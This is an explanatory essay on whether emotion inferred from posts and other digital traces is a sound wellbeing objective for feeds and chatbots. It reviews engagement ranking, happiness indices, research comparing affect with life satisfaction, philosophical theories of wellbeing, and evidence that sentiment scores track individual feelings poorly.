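# Emotion inferred from digital traces as a wellbeing objective for AI systems

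## What it means to optimise for inferred emotion

Optimising for inferred emotion means building an AI system, such as a chatbot or the recommender system that chooses what people see in a social media feed, to raise an estimate of how good people feel. Software computes this estimate from what people do on their devices, without asking them. Companies usually build these systems to raise a different number, one that goes up when people click, watch or come back.

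Suppose a social media company optimises its feed for inferred emotion. Whenever a user writes a post, a language model scores it for positivity from 0 to 100, and the company averages each user's scores over the week. The ranking software tries different mixes of content, tracks which ones come before a rise in the average, and shows more of those. After some months the posts have become more cheerful, and the company announces that its product makes people happier. It may be right, but the posts could also have become more cheerful because gloomy users stopped posting.

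*Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (Jain, Pitsko and colleagues, 2025) describes a video feed that comes close to this. The feed estimates each user's emotion every day and ordinarily ranks videos by expected engagement. Once a user has spent about three days in a state such as "stressed" or "disappointed", a second program takes over that is rewarded for emotional recovery as well as engagement. The test ran on 1,000 simulated users over 30 simulated days, so it did not measure effects on real people. The emotion labels came from simulated activity logs. A day of steady viewing and plenty of interaction counted as "happy", and a day of much scrolling and little watching counted as "stressed".

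### Traces, feelings and proxies

A digital trace is a record that someone leaves by using a device or service, such as a post, a reaction, a viewing log or a camera image. Affect is how pleasant or unpleasant a person feels over a moment or a day. It includes short emotions, like anger at a headline, and moods, which last longer and need no particular cause. In *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems*, Hasan and Bunescu (2025) follow the psychologist Klaus Scherer in using "feeling" only for the subjective experience, not for the facial expression, tone of voice and bodily symptoms that come with it.

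That separation matters because software receives only the outward part. Felt affect is the experience itself. Expressed affect is the emotion that shows in someone's words, face or reactions, which can be stronger or weaker than what they feel, or different from it. Inferred affect is the estimate that software computes from the traces. In the imagined feed, a user might feel lonely, post a joke and get a score of 80.

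The score is then a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Researchers usually judge a proxy by its correlation with a more trusted measure. The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means a perfect positive straight-line relation between the two measures and 0 means no straight-line relation. An r of 0.5 is respectable in psychology, but because the explained share of variation is r squared, it leaves three quarters of the variation in one measure unexplained by the other. A correlation measured under one set of conditions also may not hold under others, and it does not establish how changing one quantity would affect the other.

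### How feeds and chatbots pursue a target

Early recommenders relied on people's stated preferences. GroupLens, which filtered posts on the discussion network Usenet in the mid-1990s, had readers rate posts with a single keystroke and predicted each reader's ratings from those of similar readers. *Beyond Engagement*, the nonprofit Partnership on AI's account of a workshop it held in 2020, reports that most people would not keep rating things, so designers turned to signals they could record without asking, at first clicks and purchases and later comments and watch time.

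A present-day feed starts by gathering candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from elsewhere. For each candidate, a model trained on past behaviour predicts the probability that this user will take various actions. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

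Twitter was the first major platform to publish its formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X, formerly Twitter, released new code on 20 January 2026. The engineers had removed the hand-built features and used a model derived from Grok, the language model of the AI company xAI, to make the predictions. According to the documentation of xAI's *X algorithm*, the final score is still a weighted combination of predicted engagements.

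A company sets a feed's objective by choosing which outcomes to predict and how much weight to give each. To optimise for affect, it could add the predicted change in a user's positivity score and weight it heavily. Feeds already use survey answers in this way. Facebook asks some users whether a post was worth their time. A platform can train a model on such answers to predict how everyone else would have replied, then add that prediction to the ranking formula alongside those for clicks and likes.

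Emotion fits this scheme less well than clicks do, because a click is a response to one item, whereas a person's mood on Tuesday evening depends on everything the feed has shown since Monday and on much that happened away from the phone. Engineers can use reinforcement learning when an outcome depends on many earlier actions. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, possibly much later, and learns to favour the sequences of actions that led to more reward.

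Chatbot developers use reinforcement learning too. A developer starts with a language model that can already write fluent text, has it produce several replies to the same prompt, scores each reply, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The scores often come from a second model fitted to people's choices between pairs of replies. The same procedure could instead use an estimate of the user's mood, computed from their next message, as the score. Training would then favour replies that tend to come before cheerful messages.

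### Why engagement is a distrusted objective

Engagement is a reasonable target, since a product can't help people who don't use it. Even public-interest broadcasters such as the BBC rely on engagement in their recommenders. Targeting it assumes what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), use an example to show the weakness of inferring what people want from their behaviour. A guest at a party empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it because the chips seem popular. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away.

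Their model splits the user into two decision-makers. The impulsive one, "system 1", goes on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. The reflective one, "system 2", compares each item with the value W of doing something else, and the model treats system 2's interests as the user's real interests. While system 2 remains interested, an item is worth v to it on average. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q. Separately, each item has a probability p of triggering system 1, in which case the user continues whatever system 2 prefers.

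A session therefore has two stretches. During the first, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, the user gains v − W per item. During the second, system 2 has had enough but system 1 keeps scrolling. That stretch lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. Adding the two together gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

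If the expected benefit would be negative, the user never opens the app.

For example, suppose W is 1, v is 2, q is 0.8 and p is 0. The average session is then five items long and the benefit is 5. If the platform finds more compulsive material and p rises to 0.8, sessions lengthen to nine items but the benefit drops to 1. If it instead finds material that holds the user's considered interest for longer, so that q rises to 8/9 and p stays at 0, sessions also lengthen to nine items, but the benefit rises to 9. A company that measured only session length would consider both changes equally successful. If it kept making the material more compulsive, sessions would continue to lengthen until p passed 5/6, when the user would abruptly quit.

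Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform aims only to benefit the user but cannot observe that benefit. Changing the business model would not fix this problem, but a better signal might, which is the reason to consider inferred affect. Even within the model, though, inferred affect is an imperfect measure of benefit. The model defines benefit as what a person wants on reflection, and people can enjoy chips that they would, on reflection, rather not eat. A positivity score might therefore rise as easily with p as with q.

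### What makes inferred affect attractive

Instead of inferring emotion, platforms can ask people how they are, and they do. But people stop answering if they get too many surveys, and those who answer differ from those who don't. Opt-in surveys also give a poor record of how any one person changes over time. Partnership on AI suggested paying a panel of users to answer more often, which would help but costs money and covers only the panel.

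Traces remove the need for questionnaires. In *Towards Well-Being Measurement with Social Media Across Space, Time and Cultures*, Kjell, Giorgi and colleagues (2023) note that estimates from social media are cheap, arrive in close to real time and require nothing from the people they describe. Because platforms store old posts, researchers can also estimate what the mood was before an unexpected event, such as a natural disaster, whereas a survey can do this only if it was already running. Traces also suit reinforcement learning, which needs a great many rewards, because a stream of posts supplies them continuously. However, a platform's users differ from the general population, and a few accounts can write most of the posts. Kjell and colleagues argue that researchers can correct for much of this by averaging each person's posts first and then weighting the people, but there is still nothing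 to score for people who don't post.

Researchers also chose affect over other parts of wellbeing partly for convenience. Kjell and colleagues point out that lists of positive and negative words and sentiment-detection software already existed, so researchers applied them to social media even when the survey they were checking against measured life satisfaction. The tools have improved a good deal since around 2010. A language model can tell "I'm feeling down" from "I'm down for it", while a word list gives "down" the same value in both.

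### The first happiness indices

In the late nineteenth century, the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonometer", an instrument "continually registering the height of pleasure experienced by an individual".

Facebook built a crude national version in 2009. Its Gross National Happiness index counted the positive and negative words in Americans' status updates and plotted the standardised difference between them for each day. The index followed a weekly cycle and jumped on public holidays, which made it look believable. For *Can Well-Being be Measured Using Facebook Status Updates?*, Wang, Kosinski and colleagues (2012) gave a standard life satisfaction questionnaire to an average of 34 Facebook users every day for a year and compared the results with the index. The correlation was negative and not significant, and they concluded that the index was a valid measure of neither wellbeing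 nor mood. The conclusion about mood seems to go beyond their evidence, since the questionnaire asks people to judge their lives as a whole and 34 responses a day give noisy data. An earlier study, which they cite, had found that happier people use more positive words and fewer negative ones in their updates. The two findings are compatible, because a difference between people need not show up in the daily total for a whole country.

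The Twitter hedonometer estimates the happiness of a body of text from the words in it. For *Temporal patterns of happiness and information in a global social network* (2011), Dodds, Harris and colleagues paid people online to rate how each of 10,222 common words made them feel, from 1 (sad) to 9 (happy), with 50 ratings per word. "Laughter" averaged 8.50, "food" 7.44, "greed" 3.06 and "terrorist" 1.30. A text's score is the average of its words' scores, weighted by how often each word occurs, after neutral words like "the" are removed. They applied this method to nearly 4.6 billion tweets from over 63 million users. A public website with daily scores followed on 30 April 2013. Yandell reported in *Website Tracks Happiness Using Twitter* that the day with the lowest score up to then was the day of the Boston Marathon bombing, two weeks earlier.

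Dodds and colleagues, who made the Hedonometer, wrote that their method captures happiness in the moment rather than a person's considered view of their life. The Hedonometer site describes its subject as "how people present themselves to the outside world", which is expressed affect. The site also explains why the day of Osama bin Laden's death scored very low, although many visitors expect it to show celebration. Some people on Twitter did celebrate, but talk of a hated man's violent death is full of unhappy words.

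Outside researchers have since lost access to much of this material. *The Human Flourishing Geographic Index* (2025), which estimates wellbeing in US counties from tweets, stops in July 2023 because Twitter ended academic access to its data that month. In *RIP Twitter API* (2024), Murtfeldt and colleagues expected the number of new Twitter studies to keep falling. The platforms still have the posts, so the organisations that run the feeds are now also the best placed to infer affect from them.

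### Describing, monitoring and maximising

Both early indices were built to describe a population, so the software's errors in reading individual posts matter less. If those errors roughly cancel out, the average over millions of people can still be informative, and the errors don't change anyone's feed.

A company that monitors its system wants to know whether a change to the product has left users better or worse off. The engineering association IEEE recommends measuring users' wellbeing before and after the change and comparing the difference with the change in a control group of non-users. For this to work, the measure must change when wellbeing does, but not merely because the product now encourages people to post differently.

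Maximising an inferred-emotion score is the most demanding use of it. The software searches an enormous range of possible feeds or replies for those that raise the score, and a feed that makes people's posts sound happier without improving their lives scores as well as one that does both. Measures often stop tracking what they stood for once they become targets, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Most of the evidence in favour of inferred emotion comes from describing populations, using posts that people wrote when no system was being optimised to make them sound happier, so it can't be assumed to apply when one is.

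### The argument for inferred affect as an objective

The case for tuning a feed or a chatbot to raise inferred affect needs three premises:

1. Good feeling is wellbeing, or stands in for it well enough.
2. Digital traces reveal what people feel.
3. The link between the traces and wellbeing survives when a system acts to raise the measure.

If all three hold, inferred affect is a suitable objective. Each calls for different evidence. The first is partly a philosophical question about what makes a life go well and partly an empirical one about how closely feeling good correlates with the rest. The second is a measurement question, and the answer may differ between one person's posts and a whole country's. The third requires experiments that change what people see and then measure their wellbeing without relying on inferred emotion, because correlations observed without intervention are of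 little use here.

The consequences also depend on which premise is false. Someone who rejects only the third can still use inferred affect to describe populations, but if the second is false, the measure has little use for any purpose.

A defender can argue that inferred affect need not be a good proxy for wellbeing, only a better one than clicks and viewing time, which most feeds optimise for today. This is a fair point, and it makes the first premise much easier to accept. It supports the third less, because a measure can track wellbeing better than engagement does in ordinary conditions and still become less accurate faster once a system optimises for it. The argument also makes it reasonable to compare inferred affect with every other signal a company could use, including the surveys it was supposed to replace.

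## How feeling good differs from being satisfied with life and from living well

A designer who tries to raise people's wellbeing by raising their affect has to assume that feeling good either is wellbeing or moves closely with it. Psychologists distinguish affect from life satisfaction, which is a person's own judgement of how well their life is going overall. Eudaimonic wellbeing, named after Aristotle's word for a flourishing life, covers meaning, purpose, autonomy and good functioning, and someone can have a lot of it without feeling especially good. Researchers often measure more than one of these in the same people, so they can check how closely the measures agree.

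### How researchers measure each one

| Method | What it measures | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| PANAS | Affect | Rate 20 words, such as "enthusiastic" and "nervous", from 1 to 5 |
| Experience sampling | Affect | Answer "How do you feel right now?" several times a day |
| Day reconstruction method | Affect | Divide yesterday into episodes and rate their feelings in each |
| Cantril ladder | Life satisfaction | Choose a step from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best) |
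| Satisfaction With Life Scale | Life satisfaction | Agree or disagree with five statements, such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" |
| Meaning question | Eudaimonic wellbeing | Rate from 0 to 10 how far "the things you do in your life are worthwhile" |

David Watson, Lee Anna Clark and Auke Tellegen published the PANAS, or Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, in 1988. It has ten positive words and ten negative ones, and researchers add up the ratings for each set separately. The instructions can refer to this moment, the past week or life in general, so two studies that both used the PANAS may have measured different things. The positive words are mostly energetic, like "excited", "alert" and "determined", so somebody who spent a contented evening in an armchair could get a low positive score.

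Experience sampling, usually done through a phone app that prompts people at random times, relies very little on memory. But taking part is a nuisance, and the people who agree to it are not a random sample of the population. In 2004, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues introduced the day reconstruction method as a less demanding compromise, in which people go back over the previous day episode by episode.

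People use the ladder and the Satisfaction With Life Scale to judge their lives rather than to report a feeling. To do this, they need something to compare their lives with, such as their own hopes, their neighbours' lives or their situation five years ago.

### What the OECD recommends

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes guidelines for national statistical offices that want to measure subjective wellbeing in official surveys. It uses the term to cover life evaluation, affect and eudaimonia. According to *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), the opening chapter of the guidelines' latest edition, each of the three has value in itself, and surveys should ideally cover them all. The OECD treats subjective wellbeing as one component of wellbeing, to be assessed alongside health, income, safety, social connections and other things.

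The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) includes a short set of three questions that takes about a minute to answer. The main question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", which is the one the OECD would keep if a survey had room for only one. The other two ask how worthwhile people find the things they do and how much pain they have felt over the past seven days.

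The 2013 edition also included three questions about how happy, worried and depressed people had felt the day before. In an annex to the new edition, the OECD (2025) gives two main reasons for dropping them from the short set. The first is that a person's previous day may have been unusual, so the answers are informative only in surveys of at least 2,000 people, and preferably 5,000. The second is that affect consists of several positive and negative states, and no single question can cover them all. The pain question in the short set is meant as one example of affect, not a summary of it. The OECD still recommends asking about happiness, worry, calm and sadness in large enough surveys.

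The OECD also advises survey offices to measure positive and negative feelings separately, because a person can feel plenty of both within a day. A single positivity score, whether reported or inferred, can't describe a day in which someone goes to a funeral in the morning and laughs with cousins all evening. The OECD also tells offices not to let one member of a household answer for another. A company that infers people's affect from their posts is answering for them too, usually while knowing less about them than a relative would.

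### Income

Income is the best-known case in which affect and life satisfaction seem to diverge, although part of the gap came from the questions used to measure them.

Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of US residents. People placed themselves on the Cantril ladder and said whether they had felt various emotions during a lot of the previous day. Ladder scores rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of income. People with higher incomes also reported more positive feelings and less sadness, worry and stress, but only up to about $75,000 a year. People in households with incomes above $120,000 scored 0.23 points higher on the ladder than those in households with $90,000 to $120,000, but the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the emotions.

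Other circumstances also had uneven effects. A college degree was associated with a clearly higher ladder score but almost no difference in positive affect. Spending the previous day alone was associated with a drop in positive affect seven times as large as the gain associated with a high income, but the drop in ladder score was only three quarters as large as the corresponding gain. This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference between the measures, because the survey asked about company and emotions for the same day.

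*Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) used experience sampling to test whether people's feelings stop improving above a certain income. A phone app asked 33,391 employed US adults how they felt at random moments, on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good", and collected about 1.7 million reports. Average feeling rose with the logarithm of income, at almost the same rate below and above $80,000. Life satisfaction also rose, and its correlation with log income (0.17) was stronger than that of momentary feeling (0.09).

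Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked together to explain the contradiction, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) found the plateau in the phone data too, but only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people. Their feelings improved with income up to about $100,000 and hardly at all after that, perhaps because money does little to relieve heartbreak, bereavement or clinical depression. Among people in the middle of the happiness range, feelings improved steadily with income. Among the happiest 30%, they improved faster above $100,000 than below it.

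The 2010 analysis had missed this because its yes-or-no questions could identify unhappy people but not distinguish the fairly happy from the very happy. People on high incomes already gave 89% of the possible positive answers, on average, so their scores could not rise much further.

Income is weakly related to life satisfaction and even more weakly to how good people feel. As Killingsworth and colleagues point out, median feeling differed by only about five points on a 100-point scale between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. The evidence no longer supports the claim that satisfaction keeps rising with income while good feeling stops rising at $75,000. All of these figures compare different people at one time, so they don't establish how a pay rise would change a person's satisfaction or feelings.

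### Parents

Parenthood shows the difference between daily feeling and meaning more clearly. Kahneman and colleagues first tried the day reconstruction method on 909 employed women in Texas, who rated their positive feelings from 0 to 6. These ratings averaged 3.86 while the women looked after their children, 3.73 during housework and 4.19 while they watched television. In the Gallup data, Kahneman and Deaton found that people with children at home reported more sadness and worry and much more stress, but their positive feelings were no lower and their ladder scores were only slightly lower.

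Parents in a European study reported more meaning in life than adults without children, but not more satisfaction. According to the University of Cologne, its sociologists Ansgar Hudde and Marita Jacob used survey answers from over 43,000 people in thirty countries for the paper, *Parenthood in Europe: Not More Life Satisfaction, but More Meaning in Life*. Respondents said how satisfied they were with their lives and how far they felt that what they did was valuable and worthwhile. Both mothers and fathers reported more meaning, whatever their nationality or social status, while satisfaction depended much more on circumstances. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that mothers were less satisfied than fathers, and that in Scandinavia parents and childfree people hardly differed in satisfaction.

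The evidence on parents' mood is less settled than the evidence on their sense of meaning. In 2013, Katherine Nelson and colleagues reported that American parents, especially fathers, felt better on average than people without children. People who become parents also differ from those who don't in ways that surveys can't fully adjust for. Still, if the Texan ratings are a reliable guide, a system rewarded for improving someone's mood during an evening would encourage watching television over looking after a toddler.

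### Remembered feelings

People's memory of an experience can differ from how it felt at the time. In a 1993 experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, volunteers held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree. The longer trial added more pain, but about 70% of the volunteers chose it when they had to repeat one. Its ending was milder, and people's memories of an experience seem to depend heavily on its worst moment and its end, and very little on its length.

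These volunteers chose badly if wellbeing is the sum of how each moment feels, but perhaps not if people's own view of their past deserves more weight.

The difference also complicates measurement. Killingsworth notes that people reporting how they felt over the past month must sum up a period of their life, much as they do when they rate their satisfaction. Remembered feelings may therefore agree with life satisfaction more closely than their feelings at the time did. Many digital traces have the same problem. For example, a post written a week after a holiday describes the holiday as the writer remembers it.

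### How closely affect and life satisfaction agree

In Kahneman and Deaton's data, the correlation between each measure of emotion and the ladder was weaker than 0.31. This probably understates the relationship, because a few yes-or-no answers about one day are a noisy measure of how somebody usually feels. Questionnaires about how people generally feel tend to correlate with life satisfaction at around 0.4 to 0.5, though some of the increase may come from asking people for two similar judgements.

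At these correlations, many people are above average on one measure and below average on the other. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 means that about a third of the people who feel better than average are less satisfied with their lives than average. At 0.3, it's about 40%.

Countries also rank differently on life satisfaction and on feeling good. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the World Happiness Report 2026, ranks countries by their average position on the Cantril ladder. Finland comes first, followed by Iceland, Denmark and Costa Rica. When the chapter ranks countries by how many people laughed a lot, enjoyed themselves or learned something interesting the day before, six of the top ten are in Latin America and only one is in Western Europe.

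Income per person, healthy life expectancy, social support, freedom, generosity and corruption together account for 76% of the variation in national average ladder scores, 43% of the variation in positive emotions and 35% of the variation in negative ones. With the other factors held constant, countries with higher incomes have higher ladder scores but no more positive emotion. Having someone to count on and feeling free to choose one's life are each associated with higher ladder scores and more positive emotion.

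Helliwell and colleagues take this as a reason to rank by the ladder, which they consider a more complete and stable measure of people's quality of life. Someone who favors measuring affect could reply that the ladder tracks income so closely partly because of its wording. August Nilsson and colleagues found in 2024 that describing the scale as a ladder makes people think about power and wealth more than other wordings do.

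Changes over time are more relevant to a target, and the measures can diverge here too. Between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025, ladder scores rose significantly in 79 of 136 countries and fell significantly in 41, yet negative emotions have become more common in every region.

Emotion is still related to ladder scores. When Helliwell and colleagues added emotions to their model, a country with 10 percentage points more positive emotion had a ladder score about 0.2 points higher, other things being equal. Negative emotion made no detectable difference. They infer that positive emotions support people's evaluations of their lives. This is plausible, but a correlation between national averages can't rule out that the evaluations influence the emotions.

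Country rankings change again when wellbeing is defined more broadly. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 22 countries. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, Indonesia had the highest combined score for flourishing and Japan the lowest, while Sweden, usually near the top for life evaluation, came in the middle. Harvard's Human Flourishing Program adds that people in richer countries tend to report less meaning and purpose. The exact order deserves some caution because the study covers so few countries and its questions were translated into many languages.

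### Four theories of wellbeing

These studies show that feeling, satisfaction and meaning are different things. They can't show which of the three is wellbeing, because that depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, a question philosophers answer in four main ways.

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain, and that everything else is good for people only because it brings pleasure or prevents pain. If they are right, the right goal is to improve how people feel over their whole lives. Hedonists would therefore reject a pleasant week that led to a miserable year.

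According to life satisfaction theories, people do well when they judge their own lives favourably. L. W. Sumner, who defended a well-known version in 1996, added that the judgement must be informed and the person's own, not a product of manipulation or conditioning. Affect matters mainly as one of the things people consider when they judge. Sumner's condition poses a problem for recommender systems because they influence what their users know about and compare themselves with.

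Desire theorists say that people do well to the extent that they get what they want, or what they would want if they were well informed. On this view, a runner who badly wants to finish a marathon is better off for finishing it, even if the last hour is horrible. Economists' concept of revealed preference is related to this view, as is the reflective "system 2" in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Most people want to feel good, so a rise in affect usually adds to their wellbeing, but they also want other things and will sometimes give up good feeling to get them.

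According to objective-list theorists, certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. These lists commonly include friendship, knowledge, achievement and health. They usually include pleasure too, so feeling better counts as a gain, but a system that made people feel better by taking up time they would have spent with friends could leave them worse off overall.

### The experience machine

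The standard objection to hedonism comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines a machine that can give people any experience they like. They float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, unaware that they are there, and it seems to them that they are writing a great novel or making a friend. He asks whether people should plug in for life.

Most people say they would not plug into Nozick's experience machine, which would simulate any life they chose. Nozick suggests that they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it, and that they want contact with a reality that nobody has manufactured. If those things matter to how well a life goes, wellbeing involves more than pleasure.

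One of several hedonist replies is that people may refuse Nozick's experience machine because they prefer whatever situation they are already in. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the story. Participants imagined learning that their life so far had been a simulation, and then chose whether to leave it. When they had no information about the life outside, 46% preferred to stay. When they were told they would wake up as prisoners, 87% did. If contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick thought, more of them should have left. However, slightly more than half of those given no information chose to leave, so the results give hedonism little support either.

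Another reply is that people can care about things other than their own wellbeing. A father may refuse the machine because his children need him, so his refusal isn't evidence about whether he would be better off inside. That seems right for some refusals, but it explains less well why people with no such ties still don't want to plug in.

Some hedonists revise the theory instead. Fred Feldman has considered a version in which a pleasure is worth more when it is taken in something true, so that enjoying a real friendship counts for more than enjoying an imaginary one. This may save hedonism, but affect would still be an inadequate measure of wellbeing. A person with loyal friends and a person whose friends are only pretending can feel equally good, and even a perfectly accurate measure of affect would rate them the same.

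### Grief and contentment with deprivation

A pill that ended a widow's grief the day after her husband's funeral would make her feel better immediately, but many people would think she had reason to refuse it. Grief is part of how she cares about him, and on reflection she may not want to be cheerful that week.

A hedonist can argue that a widow's grief is bad for her because it hurts, even if it is an appropriate reaction. Someone incapable of grief would probably also be incapable of close attachment, and so would miss a great deal of pleasure over a lifetime. This is a good defence of hedonism, but it gives much less support to a system that scores people's affect by the week, because such a system would learn to keep photographs of her husband out of sight if they made her sad. The OECD similarly notes that it is normal, and even healthy, to experience negative emotions in ordinary life.

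The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1980s that people living with poverty or subordination often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop wanting what they have no hope of getting. A woman whose family has never allowed her to study or work might report good moods and high satisfaction, and she might have few unfulfilled desires. Her life would rate highly on affect, on life satisfaction and on simple desire theories. An objective-list theorist can say what is missing, and so can a desire theorist who asks what she would want if she knew more about the alternatives.

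A hedonist may answer that if she really is content, she is better off than outsiders assume, and that her treatment can still be unjust. The hedonist can add that deprivation usually does hurt. Poor people in the United States, for example, have evidently not adapted enough to feel fine. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, 38% of people without a headache reported sadness or worry if their income was below $1,000 a month, compared with 19% if it was at least $3,000. Among people with a headache, the figures were 70% and 38%.

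Sen's argument works even if not everyone adapts completely, as long as people can come to feel better either because their situation improves or because they expect less, and a measure of affect registers both in the same way.

### Whether the scales measure wellbeing

Psychologists usually check a new scale statistically, by testing which answers go together, whether people give similar answers a few weeks later, and whether the total correlates with other measures and later events. Agreement between two measures meant to capture the same thing is called convergent validity.

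The philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron argued in *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (2016) that the way psychologists normally check wellbeing scales is inadequate. Researchers tend to rely on correlations and avoid the question of what wellbeing is. But scales can agree with each other even if they all leave out the same thing.

The scales also predict some of what people later do. The OECD cites research in which dissatisfaction with a job predicted quitting and dissatisfaction with a marriage predicted divorce. These results are good evidence that the answers reflect something real in people's lives, but they don't show whether it is wellbeing, a part of it, or only one of its causes.

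In *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* (2008), Haybron is more sympathetic to affect than to life satisfaction. Haybron argues that people can be satisfied with their lives out of gratitude or stoicism even when things are going badly, so their reported satisfaction partly reflects the attitude they have decided to take. Haybron identifies happiness with a person's whole emotional condition, including how easily they become anxious or cheerful, and regards it as an important part of wellbeing. On this view, the brief pleasure of eating a biscuit barely matters to happiness, while constant background stress matters a great deal, even if the person has stopped noticing it. Adding up pleasant moments would therefore be a poor way to measure happiness, and asking people how happy they are would sometimes be a poor way too.

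In *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017), Alexandrova argues that what counts as doing well depends on who is asking, about whom and why, and doubts that one measure could suit every purpose. Alexandrova's account of young children's wellbeing includes developing abilities they will need later, along with curiosity, exploration and emotional security. By this standard, a cheerful child who was learning nothing would not be doing well. A platform with users of all ages might therefore need more than one definition of wellbeing, and somebody would have to choose them on partly ethical grounds.

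### Affect as a part of wellbeing

The arguments above suggest that wellbeing involves more than affect, but they don't show that affect is no part of it. Nozick's machine is an objection to the view that only experience counts, and someone who refuses to plug in can still prefer a pleasant life to an unpleasant one. Parents may accept stress for the sake of meaning, but most would prefer less stress if they could keep the meaning.

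All four kinds of theory give affect some role. Hedonists treat it as the whole of wellbeing, and most objective-list theorists count it as one item on the list. On the other two views, it matters because people want to feel good and take their feelings into account when they judge their lives. Viewing time has no comparable role in any of the four. A designer whose only alternative is to maximise viewing time therefore has a reasonable case for preferring felt affect.

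Low mood is also better evidence of how someone's life is going than good mood is. A person who feels wretched for months is doing badly in at least one important respect on almost any of these views, and usually in several. A cheerful person may feel that way because life is going well, because they have stopped expecting much, or because they don't know something that would upset them.

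## How well one person's words show what that person feels

A designer who wants to improve how people feel rather than increase viewing time has to find out what they feel, and their posts and messages are an obvious source. For a personalised feed or a chatbot, the estimate has to be roughly right about each person, not just about the average user, and should preferably show whether that person feels better today than yesterday.

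### Three ways to score a sentence

Suppose somebody posts "lol I love Mondays".

The simplest way to score the post is to count its emotion words. Psychologists often use a program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which has lists of words for positive emotion, negative emotion, anger, anxiety and sadness. A text's score is the percentage of its words that appear on a list. "Love" is on the positive list, so this post scores 0% for negative emotion and 25% for positive emotion, or 50% if the positive list also includes "lol". LIWC counts the words the same way even if the post is sarcastic.

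Another method is to train a model on labeled texts. For *Two Americas of Well-Being* (2025), human coders read 4,581 tweets and recorded whether each one referred to happiness or life satisfaction and, if so, whether the tone was low, medium or high. The researchers then trained a language model to reproduce these labels. If the coders had marked enough weary jokes about Mondays as low, the model would probably mark this one as low too. It would estimate what a reader thinks the author is expressing, because the labels record only the coders' readings.

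Researchers can also train a model on many people's posts and their own answers to a questionnaire, so that it learns which words tend to go with high scores. "Lol", "love" and "Mondays" would each move the estimate slightly. Perhaps people who mention Mondays often have office jobs they dislike, and people who write "lol" are younger than average. A model like this can predict who is satisfied with life without detecting what anyone feels, because words also carry information about age, income and occupation.

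The newest method is to ask a large language model to rate how good the author feels, for example from 0 to 100. It would very likely detect the sarcasm and return something like 35. Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions in the Daily Lives*, point out that users can't see which words led to the rating and that the same question can produce different answers on different occasions. The rating may also be wrong even if the model detects the sarcasm, because the author could be miserable, mildly bored or in an excellent mood.

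The emotion measured in a text can depend heavily on the scoring method. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures* compared LIWC's scores with a large language model's scores for the same daily texts. The scores correlated at 0.63 for positive emotion, 0.38 for negative emotion and only 0.08 for anxiety.

### What word counts miss

Researchers gave the PANAS to 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users and compared their answers with the emotion words in their posts. The correlations were only about 0.1 to 0.2. They hardly improved when the researchers tried posts from different periods around the survey, or looked only at people who said they often expressed emotions on social media.

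The PANAS answers in that comparison described how people generally feel. *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window* (Kross, Verduyn and colleagues, 2019) used experience sampling instead, which is a fairer test of whether posts reflect passing feelings. In four studies of young adults, neither people's feelings during the day nor their use of emotion words on Facebook predicted the other. When Kross and colleagues simulated much larger datasets, they found statistically significant relationships, but in three of the six models these went in the wrong direction. A platform with billions of posts will easily find significant relationships, so finding them is weak evidence that a score measures affect.

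Everyday speech seems to have the same problem. In 2020, Jessie Sun and colleagues reported that LIWC's emotion scores for speech captured by a wearable recorder were not significantly associated with how the speakers said they felt.

Human judges did better than word counts. Their ratings of the emotion in the Facebook posts that Kross and colleagues had collected consistently predicted how the writers felt, so the posts did contain information about feelings that the word counts did not capture.

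In *Emotion in Social Media*, Panger (2017) studied how closely people's posts matched their emotions. For a week, 344 Facebook users and 352 Twitter users reported their emotions several times a day. They also rated how negative or positive their own recent posts were. The average rating of a person's posts correlated with their average reported emotion over the same period at 0.44 on Facebook and 0.47 on Twitter. When Panger scored the posts with LIWC instead, the correlations fell to 0.09 and 0.06, and neither was significant.

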